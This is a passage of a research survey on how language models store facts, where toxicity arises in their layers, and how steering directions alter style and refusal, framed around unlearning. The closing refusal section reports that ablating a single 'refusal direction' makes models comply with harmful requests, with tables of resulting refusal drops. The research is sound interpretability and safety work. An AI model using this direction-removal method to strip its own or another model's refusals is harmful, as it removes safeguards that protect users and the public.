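- The neurons that feed the extraction head should be the ones that combine the two names. In the median case, only about 23% of a neuron's response to the combination arose in that neuron, and earlier layers had already computed the rest.

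The evidence also counted against a second hypothesis, that the first few layers scramble each name into a distinctive code and later layers match the codes to sports. If that were right, a probe's accuracy at identifying the sport should stay low through the scrambling layers and then jump, but it rose fairly smoothly. The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure scrambling wouldn't do. A weaker version, in which scrambling and lookup overlap, might still be true, but the researchers found it extremely hard to test.

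One neuron did respond more to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also fired on the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links", and the model did not rely on it alone to recall any player's sport. Removing it would make the model somewhat worse on baseball players in general without making it forget a particular player.

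The team essentially gave up after six or seven person-months. Their test may have been too small to settle the matter, since it used only 1,500 facts to study layers with 50,000 neurons in total. Still, the failure matters for anyone hoping to delete a fact by finding its neuron. The researchers could identify the layers that looked up an athlete's sport, and could even copy the result out of the residual stream, but they couldn't identify the weights that encoded any one athlete's sport.

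### Larger and newer models

GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 2.8B are old models with at most 6 billion parameters, but Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found a similar lookup stage in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport at each layer and looked for the layers where accuracy rose quickly. A probe with a few fixed answers wouldn't work for a more varied collection of facts, so for those they traced backwards from the answer, finding first the components that directly changed its score and then the MLP layers that acted through those components.

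In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) used causal tracing on 100 entities from an unlearning benchmark. MLP layers again influenced the answer more than attention layers did, and disabling MLP layers removed more of the effect than disabling attention layers. In their plots, MLP layers dominate at the subject's last token and attention matters late, as in GPT-2 XL. But they describe the MLP advantage as mainly in the higher layers and at the final token, which fits the original account less well.

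Since tracing can't show which weights store a fact, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested the weights directly in *Where Identity Lives*. They fine-tuned a copy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which accepts images as well as text, on profiles of individuals. Then they transplanted weights from the copy into the original model. Transplanting only the MLP weights restored about 80% as much as transplanting both the MLP and attention weights, and transplanting only the attention weights restored 58% as much. These add up to more than 100%, so the MLP and attention weights must partly duplicate each other.

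*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts for each. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLP layers mattered most at the subject's last token. But in the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built from them, restoring the output of early attention layers also had a large effect.

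Their second test seemed to contradict this. They restored the activations but kept the most important attention or MLP layers corrupted, and measured how much of the restored effect disappeared:

| Model | Loss with attention corrupted | Loss with MLP corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

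By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLP layers as much as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues suspected that information was bypassing the corrupted attention layers, so they ran a third test, setting the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. In this test, early attention mattered in most Qwen models, but also in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. They concluded that Qwen stores a substantial part of its facts in early attention layers.

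Another possible explanation is that early attention in Qwen brings the parts of a name together before the MLP layers look anything up, as it does in Pythia. Disabling early attention would then ruin recall even if every fact were in the MLP weights, because the MLP layers would receive only part of the name. This would also explain why corrupting the MLP layers did so much damage. Transplanting weights between two Qwen models, as Ko and colleagues did with LLaVA, could help decide between the two explanations. For now, the location of lookup is less certain in Qwen than in the older GPT models, and all of these experiments used models much smaller than today's largest.

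### More than one route

Tracing and blocking cannot easily separate different routes to the same fact, because overwriting the stream at one point also erases what earlier layers wrote there. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by changing weights instead of activations. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma 1.1, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B on invented facts, mainly about which actors had starred together in made-up films. They then ran the original model with the fine-tuned weights swapped in at chosen token positions.

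Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and the final token gave almost the full performance of the fine-tuned model, while using them everywhere else gave almost none. In some models and sentence types, one of the two places was enough.

The result for the final token is a problem for the three-step account. When only the final token is processed with the new weights, the actor's name is processed with weights that never learned the new fact. The fact therefore can't be in the stream at the name, and the model has to retrieve it at the final token. Nief and colleagues traced this second route in Gemma and Llama 3 largely to the matrix that writes attention's output into the stream and to the MLP layers in the last quarter of the model. The route was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, the kind of model that the three-step account comes from, so researchers who studied only those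 models could easily have underestimated it.

All these facts came from fine-tuning, and a model may store what it learned in its original training differently. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model. Together, the two positions again gave nearly full performance, but each route alone was weaker than it had been with the invented films.

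Even when the answer comes out of a single forward pass in the ordinary way, several components contribute to it. Because layers only add to the stream, the score of a token $w$ is a sum (again leaving out layer normalisation):

$$e_w \cdot h = e_w \cdot h_0 + \sum_j e_w \cdot \text{head}_j + \sum_\ell e_w \cdot \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_0$ is the original vector of the final token, and the other terms are what each attention head and MLP layer adds at that position. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, measured these terms, mostly in Pythia 2.8B, on a small set of prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four kinds of contribution:

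- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the names of many countries, Italy and Spain among them, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- MLP layers at the final token also raise countries in general.

The model answers "Italy" because the subject and the relation both raise that answer's score. Most of the contributions wouldn't produce the answer alone. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6 by giving it one point if it is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, then subtracting 1.5, so that only a number that passes both tests scores above zero.

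Subject heads can also extract attributes irrelevant to the question. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised the score of "basketball". Extraction is therefore less selective than the three-step account implies. Some heads extract the same kind of attribute regardless of the question, and other components must outweigh them for the model to answer correctly.

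In the divisibility example, if you disable the test for 3, the number 12 scores −0.5 and the answer becomes "no", although the test for 2 still works. Similarly, unlearning that weakens a few heads might make "Spain" score higher than "Italy" while the early layers still add Italy to the stream at "Colosseum". A wrong answer would then be poor evidence of how much of the fact was left.

### The same fact asked another way

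The woman who wants her address removed is probably thinking of questions like "Where does she live?", but someone might also ask who lives at that address. Meng and colleagues report that the model stored the facts they edited separately in each direction. Changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" took two edits.

The three steps suggest why. Learning the first sentence strengthens the lookup at "Space Needle" and the extraction of "Seattle". Answering the reverse question would need a lookup at "Seattle" that adds "Space Needle", and learning the first sentence doesn't build one. Chughtai and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". They add that many models use one vector for a word when reading it and a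 different one when predicting it. They call their evidence indirect because they didn't train a model on one direction and watch the weights change.

A forget set that contains only questions about the woman might therefore leave the model's answer to the reverse question unchanged. If the address appeared in the training data only in texts that began with her name, the model may never have been able to answer in reverse. If the data also included a directory organised by street, the model may have learned a second association that has to be removed separately.

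A model can start looking up a fact about a person in later layers when it is given a photograph instead of a name. Ko and colleagues asked LLaVA where a person lives, sometimes giving the name and sometimes a picture of the face. The most important MLP layers were 0 to 5 for a name and 7 to 12 for a face, presumably because the model first has to combine information from many parts of the image. An update confined to the layers used for a person's face might therefore leave the layers used for their name unchanged.

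If the three-step account is right, a question in French should trigger much the same lookup as one in English when the woman's name is spelled the same way in both languages, because the name alone is enough to start the lookup. "Germany" and "Allemagne" are different tokens, so the early layers would have to process them differently to arrive at the same attributes. These predictions would need testing for each model.

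### What matters for unlearning

The lookup starts at the woman's name or something else that identifies her, so a change to the weights could, in principle, alter the activations there without affecting how the model handles most other text.

The content is also specific, in that the link from Michael Jordan's name to "plays basketball" is his alone. There may well be a direction for "plays basketball" that every basketball player shares, and removing that direction would damage the model's knowledge of all of them. Different facts about Jordan depend on different neurons, so making a model forget his sport needn't affect his year of birth, and making it forget him entirely would take many separate changes.

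The distinction between lookup and extraction matters most when judging whether unlearning has removed a fact. If unlearning disables extraction, the model stops giving the address but still adds it to the stream at the woman's name, where a different prompt or a probe might recover it. Changing the lookup prevents the model from adding the address there at all. Guo and colleagues argue that methods which trace only the output tend to pick out extraction, because many facts share it, so they edit lookup layers instead. But a method that changed only the early MLP layers could miss a second lookup at the final token, from which the model might still produce the address.

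## How a language model comes to produce toxic text

Researchers can trace how a model recalls a fact by starting from the name of the fact's subject, but toxic text has no particular subject to start from. Some researchers instead start from the output and look for the parts of the model that make toxic words more likely, which has mostly pointed to later layers. Others start from the prompt and look for the layers that respond to the words that trigger toxic text, which has mostly pointed to early layers.

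### Starting from the output

Lee and colleagues began their study of GPT2-medium by training a linear probe on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. They averaged the last layer's residual stream over all the tokens of each comment and fitted a classifier to 90% of the comments. It labelled 94% of the rest correctly. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because if most comments are harmless, a classifier that always answers "non-toxic" will also be right most of the time. But when they compared the probe's weight vector $w$ with the model's output matrix, the closest tokens were nearly all obscenities, so the direction is clearly related to toxic words.

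The probe isn't part of the model, though. To find weights that push the stream in the probe's direction, they compared $w$ with the value vectors of the MLP layers:

$$\cos(v_i, w) = \frac{v_i \cdot w}{\|v_i\|\,\|w\|}$$

This cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues kept the 128 value vectors with the highest similarity, out of 98,304 in the model, and called them toxic vectors.

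The seven vectors the researchers list as examples all lie in layers 12 to 19 of the model's 24, and they promote different kinds of abuse. One in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and another in the same layer promotes sexual terms. One in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". When the researchers extracted the main directions that the 128 vectors share, the strongest was a mixture of insults and obscenities, and the next two were sexual. One of those two had a markedly gendered vocabulary, which they attribute to the dataset and the model.

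To test whether these vectors affect toxicity, the researchers gave the model 1,199 prompts chosen from RealToxicityPrompts because they elicit extremely toxic continuations. During generation, they subtracted a multiple of one vector from the stream at the last layer. An automatic classifier scored the output's toxicity. The researchers also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary writing. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

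| Vector subtracted | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.70 |
| Probe direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Strongest shared direction | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| One value vector from layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 |

Subtracting the probe direction nearly halved the toxicity score, and subtracting just one of the 98,304 value vectors lowered it by a third. The model still predicted Wikipedia text about as well as before. For the prompt "You are such a piece of", the original model's most likely next word was an obscenity, and after the subtraction it was "work". For the prompt "Holy", the most likely next word after the subtraction was "Cow", and the second most likely was "Grail".

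This is causal evidence that the direction promotes toxic words. It says less about where the toxicity came from, because the subtraction happens so late. If nothing further happened to the stream $h$, the score of each token $t$ would become

$$e_t \cdot (h - \alpha w) = e_t \cdot h - \alpha\,(e_t \cdot w)$$

where $e_t$ is the token's row in the output matrix and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The last term is the same whatever the prompt. Subtracting the direction at the end is therefore close to putting a fixed penalty on every word, large for obscenities and small or negative for the rest. A penalty like that would reduce swearing in a model whose toxicity arose in layer 2 just as well as in one whose toxicity arose in layer 19.

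Applying the logit lens at every layer gives better evidence about location. Lee and colleagues took 295 prompts that the model continued with the same swear word and plotted the word's average probability across the layers. The largest increases all came from MLP layers. In factual recall, by contrast, attention layers were more than twice as likely as MLP layers to have the eventual answer as their top token at the final position. The two experiments used different models and measures, but they suggest that a fact reaches the final position mainly through attention, while MLP layers there contribute much of the increase in a swear word's probability.

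Even so, a prompt such as "You are such a piece of" is not a very good example of a tendency. Only a few words commonly complete the phrase, so the model could have learned the rude one much as it learned that Paris follows "The Eiffel Tower is in". The same goes for "Holy". An insult that the model composes over a whole paragraph would be a better test, but none of these measurements covers one.

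### Newer models

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) repeated the probe and the subtraction on GPT2-medium, which has 355 million parameters, and on three larger models. All the probes reached at least 91% accuracy. The perplexities below are converted from the logarithms in the paper. The toxicity scores come from a different classifier, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

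| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 22 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 7 | 15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 100 | 250 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 6 | 9 |

The subtraction works in every model, but it harms language quality much more outside GPT2-medium. Perplexity more than doubled in Llama and Gemma, even though the researchers considered language quality when choosing the subtraction's strength. The toxicity direction in these models may overlap more with directions needed for ordinary text, or a single direction may capture toxicity less well.

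Neurons that directly promote toxic words were also rarer in the larger models. Yang and colleagues counted value vectors with at least one toxic word among their ten closest tokens and found 59 in GPT2-medium, 14 in Mistral, 7 in Llama and 3 in Gemma. Each of the larger models has many more neurons than GPT2-medium, so these few can hardly be the whole mechanism. DPO training leaves the toxic vectors almost unchanged, and only 2.5% to 24% of its effect comes from reducing the activations of the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the probe.

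Some of the remaining toxicity comes from neurons that nobody would pick out by reading their value vectors. Unlike ReLU, the smoother activation functions in GPT-2 and the newer models let an inactive neuron keep a small negative activation. Each neuron moves the stream along the toxicity direction by

$$\frac{m_i\,(v_i \cdot w)}{\|w\|}$$

and this is positive if both factors on top are negative. Suppose a value vector points away from toxicity, with a component of −2 along the direction, and the neuron's activation is −0.1. The neuron then adds 0.2 in favour of toxicity. That is a small push, but about 87% of the neurons in GPT2-medium have negative activations on average, as do around half of those in the other three models. Some of these value vectors are swear-word vectors in reverse: multiply one by −1 and its closest tokens are obscenities.

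A single direction may be too simple to represent toxicity. When Yang and colleagues split toxicity in GPT2-medium into three directions, most value vectors had no consistent relation to it. The same vector could point towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another. A probe that uses one "toxic" label averages over kinds of abuse that the model may handle separately. If a company removed that average direction, the model might still make threats.

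### Starting from the prompt

In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) treated toxic text much more like a fact. They used GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer model in which Meng and colleagues had traced facts, and chose about 1,298 prompts that scored as innocuous on a toxicity classifier but usually led to toxic continuations.

Tracing a fact requires a subject to corrupt and an answer to measure, but a toxic continuation has neither. Das and colleagues therefore split each prompt into phrases, scored each phrase for toxicity and used the most toxic one as the key. They used the first token of the toxic continuation as the value. In "if you grab a woman by the", for example, the key is "grab a woman" and the value is the obscenity the model produces next. They also tried other keys, including the whole prompt, its subject and its last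 phrase, but found the most toxic phrase the most intuitive choice. When they used the whole continuation as the value, the edited model often produced nonsense.

They then applied the noise version of causal tracing to the key phrase and measured how much the probability of the toxic token recovered. For most prompts, the first six layers had the strongest effect. Meng and colleagues had found that the subject's effect was strongest around layer 15 of the same model, so the toxic phrases seem to have their effect in even earlier layers than the names.

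It would be wrong to read this as proof that six layers hold the model's toxicity.

The early layers combine tokens into phrases, so restoring them may only restore information about the phrase, which any continuation depends on. Tracing harmless continuations of the same prompts would help test this. If the same six layers mattered just as much for those continuations, the result would reflect phrase processing in general rather than toxicity.

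Das and colleagues next edited the model with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that changes many associations at once. MEMIT first searches for a shift in the stream at the key phrase that makes a chosen reply more likely. It then changes the MLP weights of several layers so that together they produce this shift when the phrase appears, while disturbing their output for other text as little as possible. The chosen reply was either the first word of a harmless continuation or a canned refusal to engage with provocative prompts. The researchers edited the layers that tracing had picked out, random layers, or random layers among the first 15. These are the results for edits to several layers at once:

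| Layers edited | Chosen reply | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| Random | Harmless word | 45.8% | 129.0 |
| Random, first 15 | Harmless word | 57.7% | 133.0 |
| Traced | Harmless word | 57.4% | 98.9 |
| Random | Canned refusal | 28.6% | 106.1 |
| Random, first 15 | Canned refusal | 37.4% | 133.0 |
| Traced | Canned refusal | 53.4% | 105.6 |

Edits to random layers cut toxic outputs most, from 62.86% to 28.61%. Edits to the traced layers did much less. They raised perplexity less when the reply was a harmless word, but with the canned refusal they had practically no advantage over random layers. (Perplexity starts higher here than in the earlier tables because the researchers measured it on the toxic prompts.)

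Some of the apparent success of the random edits came from damaging the model's ability to write coherent text. In one sample, a model with random layers edited kept repeating "provocative prompts", a phrase from the canned refusal, instead of continuing the story. This counts as an improvement because the repeated phrase isn't toxic. A model with the traced layers edited continued the same prompt with a fluent article about a crowdfunding campaign. On a subset of 100 prompts, GPT-3.5 scored the text's coherence at 2.73 after random edits and 3.29 after traced ones.

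Deleting the association worked better than replacing it. For deletion, the researchers searched for the shift $\delta$ that minimises

$$\log p_\delta(o \mid x) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_\delta)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $o$ is the first toxic token, and $p$ and $p_\delta$ are the model's probabilities before and after the shift. Minimising the first term makes the toxic token less likely, as gradient ascent does. The second term measures how far the model's predictions on a standard set of prompts have moved, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. On the subset of 100 prompts, deletion in the traced layers left 22.3% of outputs toxic, compared with 31.3% for the canned refusal in the same layers. Coherence rose from 3.29 to 3.82 and perplexity was slightly lower. Deletion in random early layers reduced toxicity a little further, to 19.4%, but with a perplexity of 125.9 instead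 of 102.4.

Das and colleagues tested the edits only on the prompts they had edited, so we don't know whether the edits reduce toxicity on other prompts, which is the most important question for unlearning. If the model holds thousands of separate links between phrases and swear words, deleting 1,298 of them leaves the others intact, and the model will still produce toxic text when a user enters a phrase whose link wasn't deleted. If the links share a mechanism, the edits might reduce toxicity on those phrases too. The researchers gave toxicity the form of a fact before they started tracing, with a phrase as the key and one token as the value, so we can't learn from the tracing whether toxicity has that form in the model.

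### More evidence for early layers

Two studies from 2026 also point to early layers, without assuming that toxicity consists of separate memories. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) compared a model's activations on toxic and neutral prompts to identify the layers and neurons that differed most. They then suppressed these by scaling activations while the model ran or by making small edits to the weights. Their two methods, Meow2X and TRNE, need no retraining and consistently reduced toxicity across five models and 90 configurations while preserving the quality of the models' language. The early MLP layers encoded a disproportionate share of the toxicity, although the pattern varied with the architecture.

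Beniwal and Singh also found that relying on one automatic safety evaluator systematically underestimates toxicity. Most of the scores in these experiments come from a single classifier, so their exact values warrant some caution.

In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer instead of only the last. In their main analysis of six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each probe predicted a toxicity score from the activations, and they measured its success by the correlation between predicted and actual scores. The correlation peaked in the first third of the layers and then declined. The peak was 0.83 for the toxicity of the prompt and 0.72 for the toxicity of the model's own output, or 0.67 for the output when the probe used only the activations on the prompt.

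Sexually explicit text is often identifiable from a single word, and the probes detected it best in the lowest layers. Attacks on a group's identity depend more on context, and the probes detected them best around layer 7.

Waldis and colleagues propose that lower layers determine how toxic the text is and upper layers turn the result into words, as an alternative to Lee and colleagues' account of toxicity in the upper layers. To test whether models use this information, they skipped layers 2 to 10 of the open model OLMo, one at a time. The worst of 25 continuations became more toxic, by 2 points out of 100 on average and by 6.2 points when they skipped layer 7. For profanity, the increase reached 16 points. If these layers were the source of the toxicity, skipping one should have made the output less toxic.

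Waldis and colleagues conclude that a model produces less toxic text when it encodes more information about the toxicity of a prompt. The comparison between models supports this, since those whose activations recorded the prompt's toxicity more strongly during generation were less toxic, with a correlation of −0.89 for toxic prompts. But skipping a layer also removes work unrelated to toxicity, and a model might swear more simply because it processes the context less well. The layer-skipping result is also hard to reconcile with the success of Beniwal and Singh, unless the neurons they suppressed do something different from the rest of their layers. That is quite possible, since an early layer could contain some neurons that make an insult more likely and others that make it less likely.

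### Reading a trigger and promoting a word

The early and late findings can both be right, because the methods measure different steps. In "You are such a piece of", early layers combine the words into a phrase that often precedes an insult, and attention carries this information to the last token. There the residual stream matches the keys of neurons in later layers, whose value vectors raise the probability of obscenities. Corrupting and restoring the phrase shows where the model processes it, while matching value vectors to an output direction shows which later neurons promote the toxic word.

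Each method is also biased towards the layers it identifies. Yang and colleagues point out that the effects they measured may have grown towards the end of the model partly because their probe came from the last layer. A toxicity probe trained at one layer may not point in the same direction as one trained at another, so Lee and colleagues' search could easily have missed an early neuron that adds toxicity along a different direction. Tracing from the prompt is instead biased towards early layers, because everything later depends on the words the researcher corrupted.

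The rest of the literature fits this account only in part. *DSCD* (2025) also approaches toxicity from the output side, using a method that reads next-word predictions from intermediate layers. It places the "toxic layers" very late, around layer 28 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat, 31 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 27 of 28 in Qwen2-7B, as you'd expect if late layers promote toxic words. But recognition doesn't always come early. *Tripwire* (2026) reports that neurons involved in detecting harm and triggering refusals are nearly absent from the early layers of three models and most common in the middle, at layers 12 to 16 in two Llama models and 15 to 21 in Qwen2.5-7B.

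In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier researchers confused the components that detect toxicity with those that generate it, and damaged the model by suppressing both. They found that the best layers for detecting toxicity in models that generate text were 60% to 80% of the way through, much later than the peak that Waldis and colleagues report. The difference may come from what the researchers were trying to detect. A rude word is recognisable within the first few layers, while deciding that a whole comment is abusive can require context that the middle layers assemble.

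To reduce toxic generation, Shaik and colleagues edited the output matrix. They broke it into directions, picked those along which the residual stream had a larger component just before toxic words than before harmless ones, and reduced the matrix's response to them. The output matrix acts after the last layer, so this edit can't affect how the model processes a given text or remove what it has recognised about that text. In LLaMA-2, toxic outputs fell from 11.1% to 4.7%, though perplexity rose from 6.2 to 9.8. In Falcon, toxic outputs fell from 9.7% to 3.2% with little loss of quality.

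In GPT-2 XL, however, they fell only from 8.8% to 8.0%, probably because the method chose the wrong directions or reduced them too little. Das and colleagues traced this model's toxicity to its first six layers, but that probably doesn't explain the small drop, because every toxic word has to pass through the output matrix, whichever layer first made it likely.

### How different is this from a fact?

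The steps from a trigger to an insult look broadly similar to those of factual recall. In both cases, early layers process a phrase, attention carries the result forward, and later components raise the score of a word. This evidence does not strongly support the claim that facts and tendencies depend on different mechanisms if that claim means only that they occupy different layers.

The more promising difference is that a fact such as Michael Jordan's sport is tied to one name, while a value vector that promotes swear words isn't tied to any one prompt. Any phrase that moves the residual stream towards the vector's key will activate it, including phrases nobody has thought of. Facts also use shared parts, such as the attention head that extracts the sport for about 1,500 athletes, but that head is useful only after the lookup has supplied the right sport, whereas a toxic value vector already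 contains the toxic words.

Nobody has yet shown that many unrelated triggers converge on the same late neurons. Lee and colleagues came closest when they reduced toxicity across 1,199 prompts by subtracting one vector. But the subtraction could act as a fixed penalty on swear words, which would reduce toxicity even if each prompt produced those words through different neurons.

### An experiment that could settle it

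A patching experiment in a single model could distinguish between the accounts. It would use pairs of prompts that differ in one word but lead to very different continuations, such as "My brother is such a piece of" and "My brother is eating a piece of". The researcher would run the harmless prompt but replace its early MLP outputs at the differing word with those from the insulting prompt. If early layers detect the trigger, toxic continuations should become more likely.

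The researcher would then repeat the copying while holding the later MLP layers' contributions along the toxicity directions at their values from the harmless run. If toxicity no longer rises, the early layers were acting through the later ones, and the early and late findings describe two stages of the same mechanism. If it still rises, the early layers affect the output another way, perhaps through attention, and the toxic value vectors matter less than they seem to. The researcher could check whether the intervention had merely broken the model by holding random directions of the same size instead. The researcher should also measure the toxicity of whole continuations, not just the probability of one swear word.

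Repeating this experiment with hundreds of unrelated triggers would test whether toxicity works differently from factual recall. If holding the same small set of late contributions fixed stops the toxicity for every trigger, the model has a shared disposition that one change to the weights might remove. If each trigger needs its own set, toxicity is closer to a long list of associations, which a company would have to remove much as it removes addresses.

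## Whether style, refusal and persona resemble toxicity

Atil and colleagues make claims about generative tendencies in general but test only toxic language. A model's habits of writing formally, refusing certain requests or playing a character might work differently. If so, a method that removes toxicity could fail on these habits, and the important division might not be between facts and tendencies.

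Two findings about toxicity are worth looking for in style, refusal and persona. Subtracting a single direction reduces toxicity across more than a thousand prompts, and some of the value vectors that contribute to it promote recognisably toxic words.

Most researchers who study other tendencies find a direction without training a probe. They collect activations from texts that show the tendency and from texts that don't, average each set, and subtract:

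$$v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

They can then steer the model with $v$, but $v$ also includes anything else that differs on average between the two sets. If most of the formal texts are contracts, $v$ will point partly towards contracts. An average can also hide a lot of variation. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that a vector which works on some inputs can fail or even have the opposite effect on others.

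### Style

*Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Model* (2024) applied this method to whole categories of text, whereas earlier work had contrasted single pairs of prompts such as "love" and "hate". In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice the effect. They ran about 54,000 Reddit comments, labelled by emotion, through a version of Llama-3 8B and computed a vector for each emotion at every layer. They added one of these vectors while the model wrote, and 190 people rated the output.

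At moderate strength, the intended emotion came through and the text stayed comprehensible. The effect was largest for disgust and fear and very small for surprise, even though Diallo and colleagues had 5,839 surprised comments and fewer than 900 each for disgust and fear. They define style as how something is said rather than what is said. But their raters judged only the emotion and the quality of the text, so a fearful answer that got the facts wrong could still have scored well.

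Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, did measure content, and they included toxicity among their six styles. They asked Llama-3 8B to rewrite sentences in the opposite style, such as Shakespeare's English as modern English. They looked for MLP neurons that were highly active on one style and not on the other, then set the neurons for the original style to zero. This made the text less fluent, so they added a decoding step that compares the predictions of different layers. A classifier judged whether each rewrite had the new style:

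| Rewrite | Unmodified model | Neurons set to zero | With the decoding step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic to neutral | 47.7% | 52.6% | 55.4% |
| Neutral to toxic | 29.0% | 31.1% | 32.0% |
| Shakespeare to modern | 63.8% | 68.4% | 73.4% |
| Modern to Shakespeare | 43.8% | 44.7% | 45.1% |

Toxicity seems to behave like other styles in this experiment. The neurons for toxicity and for formality were both concentrated in the last few layers, and setting neurons to zero helped the model remove toxicity and Shakespeare's English by about the same amount. But that gain was only five percentage points, so these neurons can't account for much of either style. Most neurons also respond to both styles in a pair. When Lai and colleagues tried an existing selection method, nearly 95% of the neurons it picked for Democratic and Republican political text were the same.

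They measured content by comparing sentence embeddings, vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning, before and after the rewrite. In ten of the twelve directions, the full method scored within three points of the unmodified model. But the measure isn't very good. It scored the similarity between "Sorry about that." and a formal apology that means much the same at only 0.447. Making a complaint positive also changes what it says, yet the researchers count it as a success when the model turns a complaint about a dry slice with a weird taste into praise for a moist one.

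Formality ought to be easier to separate from content. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, looked for formality in Gemma-2-9B-IT with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. To avoid just finding slang words, they used words with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "sick", in English, Hebrew and Russian. They ranked 131,072 features by how much more often each was active on the slang sense than on the literal one.

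At layer 20, ten features made the top 100 in all three languages. When the researchers shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the overlap never exceeded seven. They then added the average direction of these ten features to the model's activations as it wrote. The text became less formal in all nine languages they tested, including six they hadn't used to find the features, such as Thai and Amharic. The Russian text used Russian slang rather than translated English slang, so adding the direction did more than raise the scores of a fixed list of English words.

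About half of the shared features promote recognisably informal words, such as "dudes", "vibes" and some profanities. Formality therefore has features somewhat like the toxic value vectors, and removing swearing might well make a model more formal too. Kialy and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully separate register from meaning, because people express register partly through the meanings and emotions they choose to convey.

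Style still differs from toxicity because every text has some register, whereas a text need not contain insults. A company that uses unlearning to remove a model's formality therefore has to decide which register should replace it.

### Refusal

Developers teach refusal mostly in post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chatbot. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the model's activations mediates refusal. Removing this direction made models follow harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

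Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, got the same result with the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Removing the direction at every layer lowered the share of harmful requests it refused from 98% to zero. Adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 75%. Subtracting a toxicity direction has a much weaker effect on toxicity. (The refusal figures come from a search for phrases such as "I can't" at the start of a reply, so a useless reply without those phrases counts as compliance.)

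Refusal may be easier to switch off than toxicity because the model's computation before the first word of the reply largely determines whether it refuses. A researcher can then intervene at that one point, much as with a one-word fact, whereas an insult can appear anywhere in a long text.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, show that the single direction is only part of how models refuse. Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that need abilities they lack, or that treat them as human. The researchers computed a separate direction for each of 11 refusal categories by comparing at least 32 prompts that call for refusal with the same number of harmless ones. The cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

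Yet adding almost any of these directions had the same effect. In Gemma-2-9B, each of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The wording of the refusals varied. The direction from questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it wasn't human, while the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

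Removing directions gave a different picture. Joad and colleagues measured what share of previously refused prompts each model stopped refusing:

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety category | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Best single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

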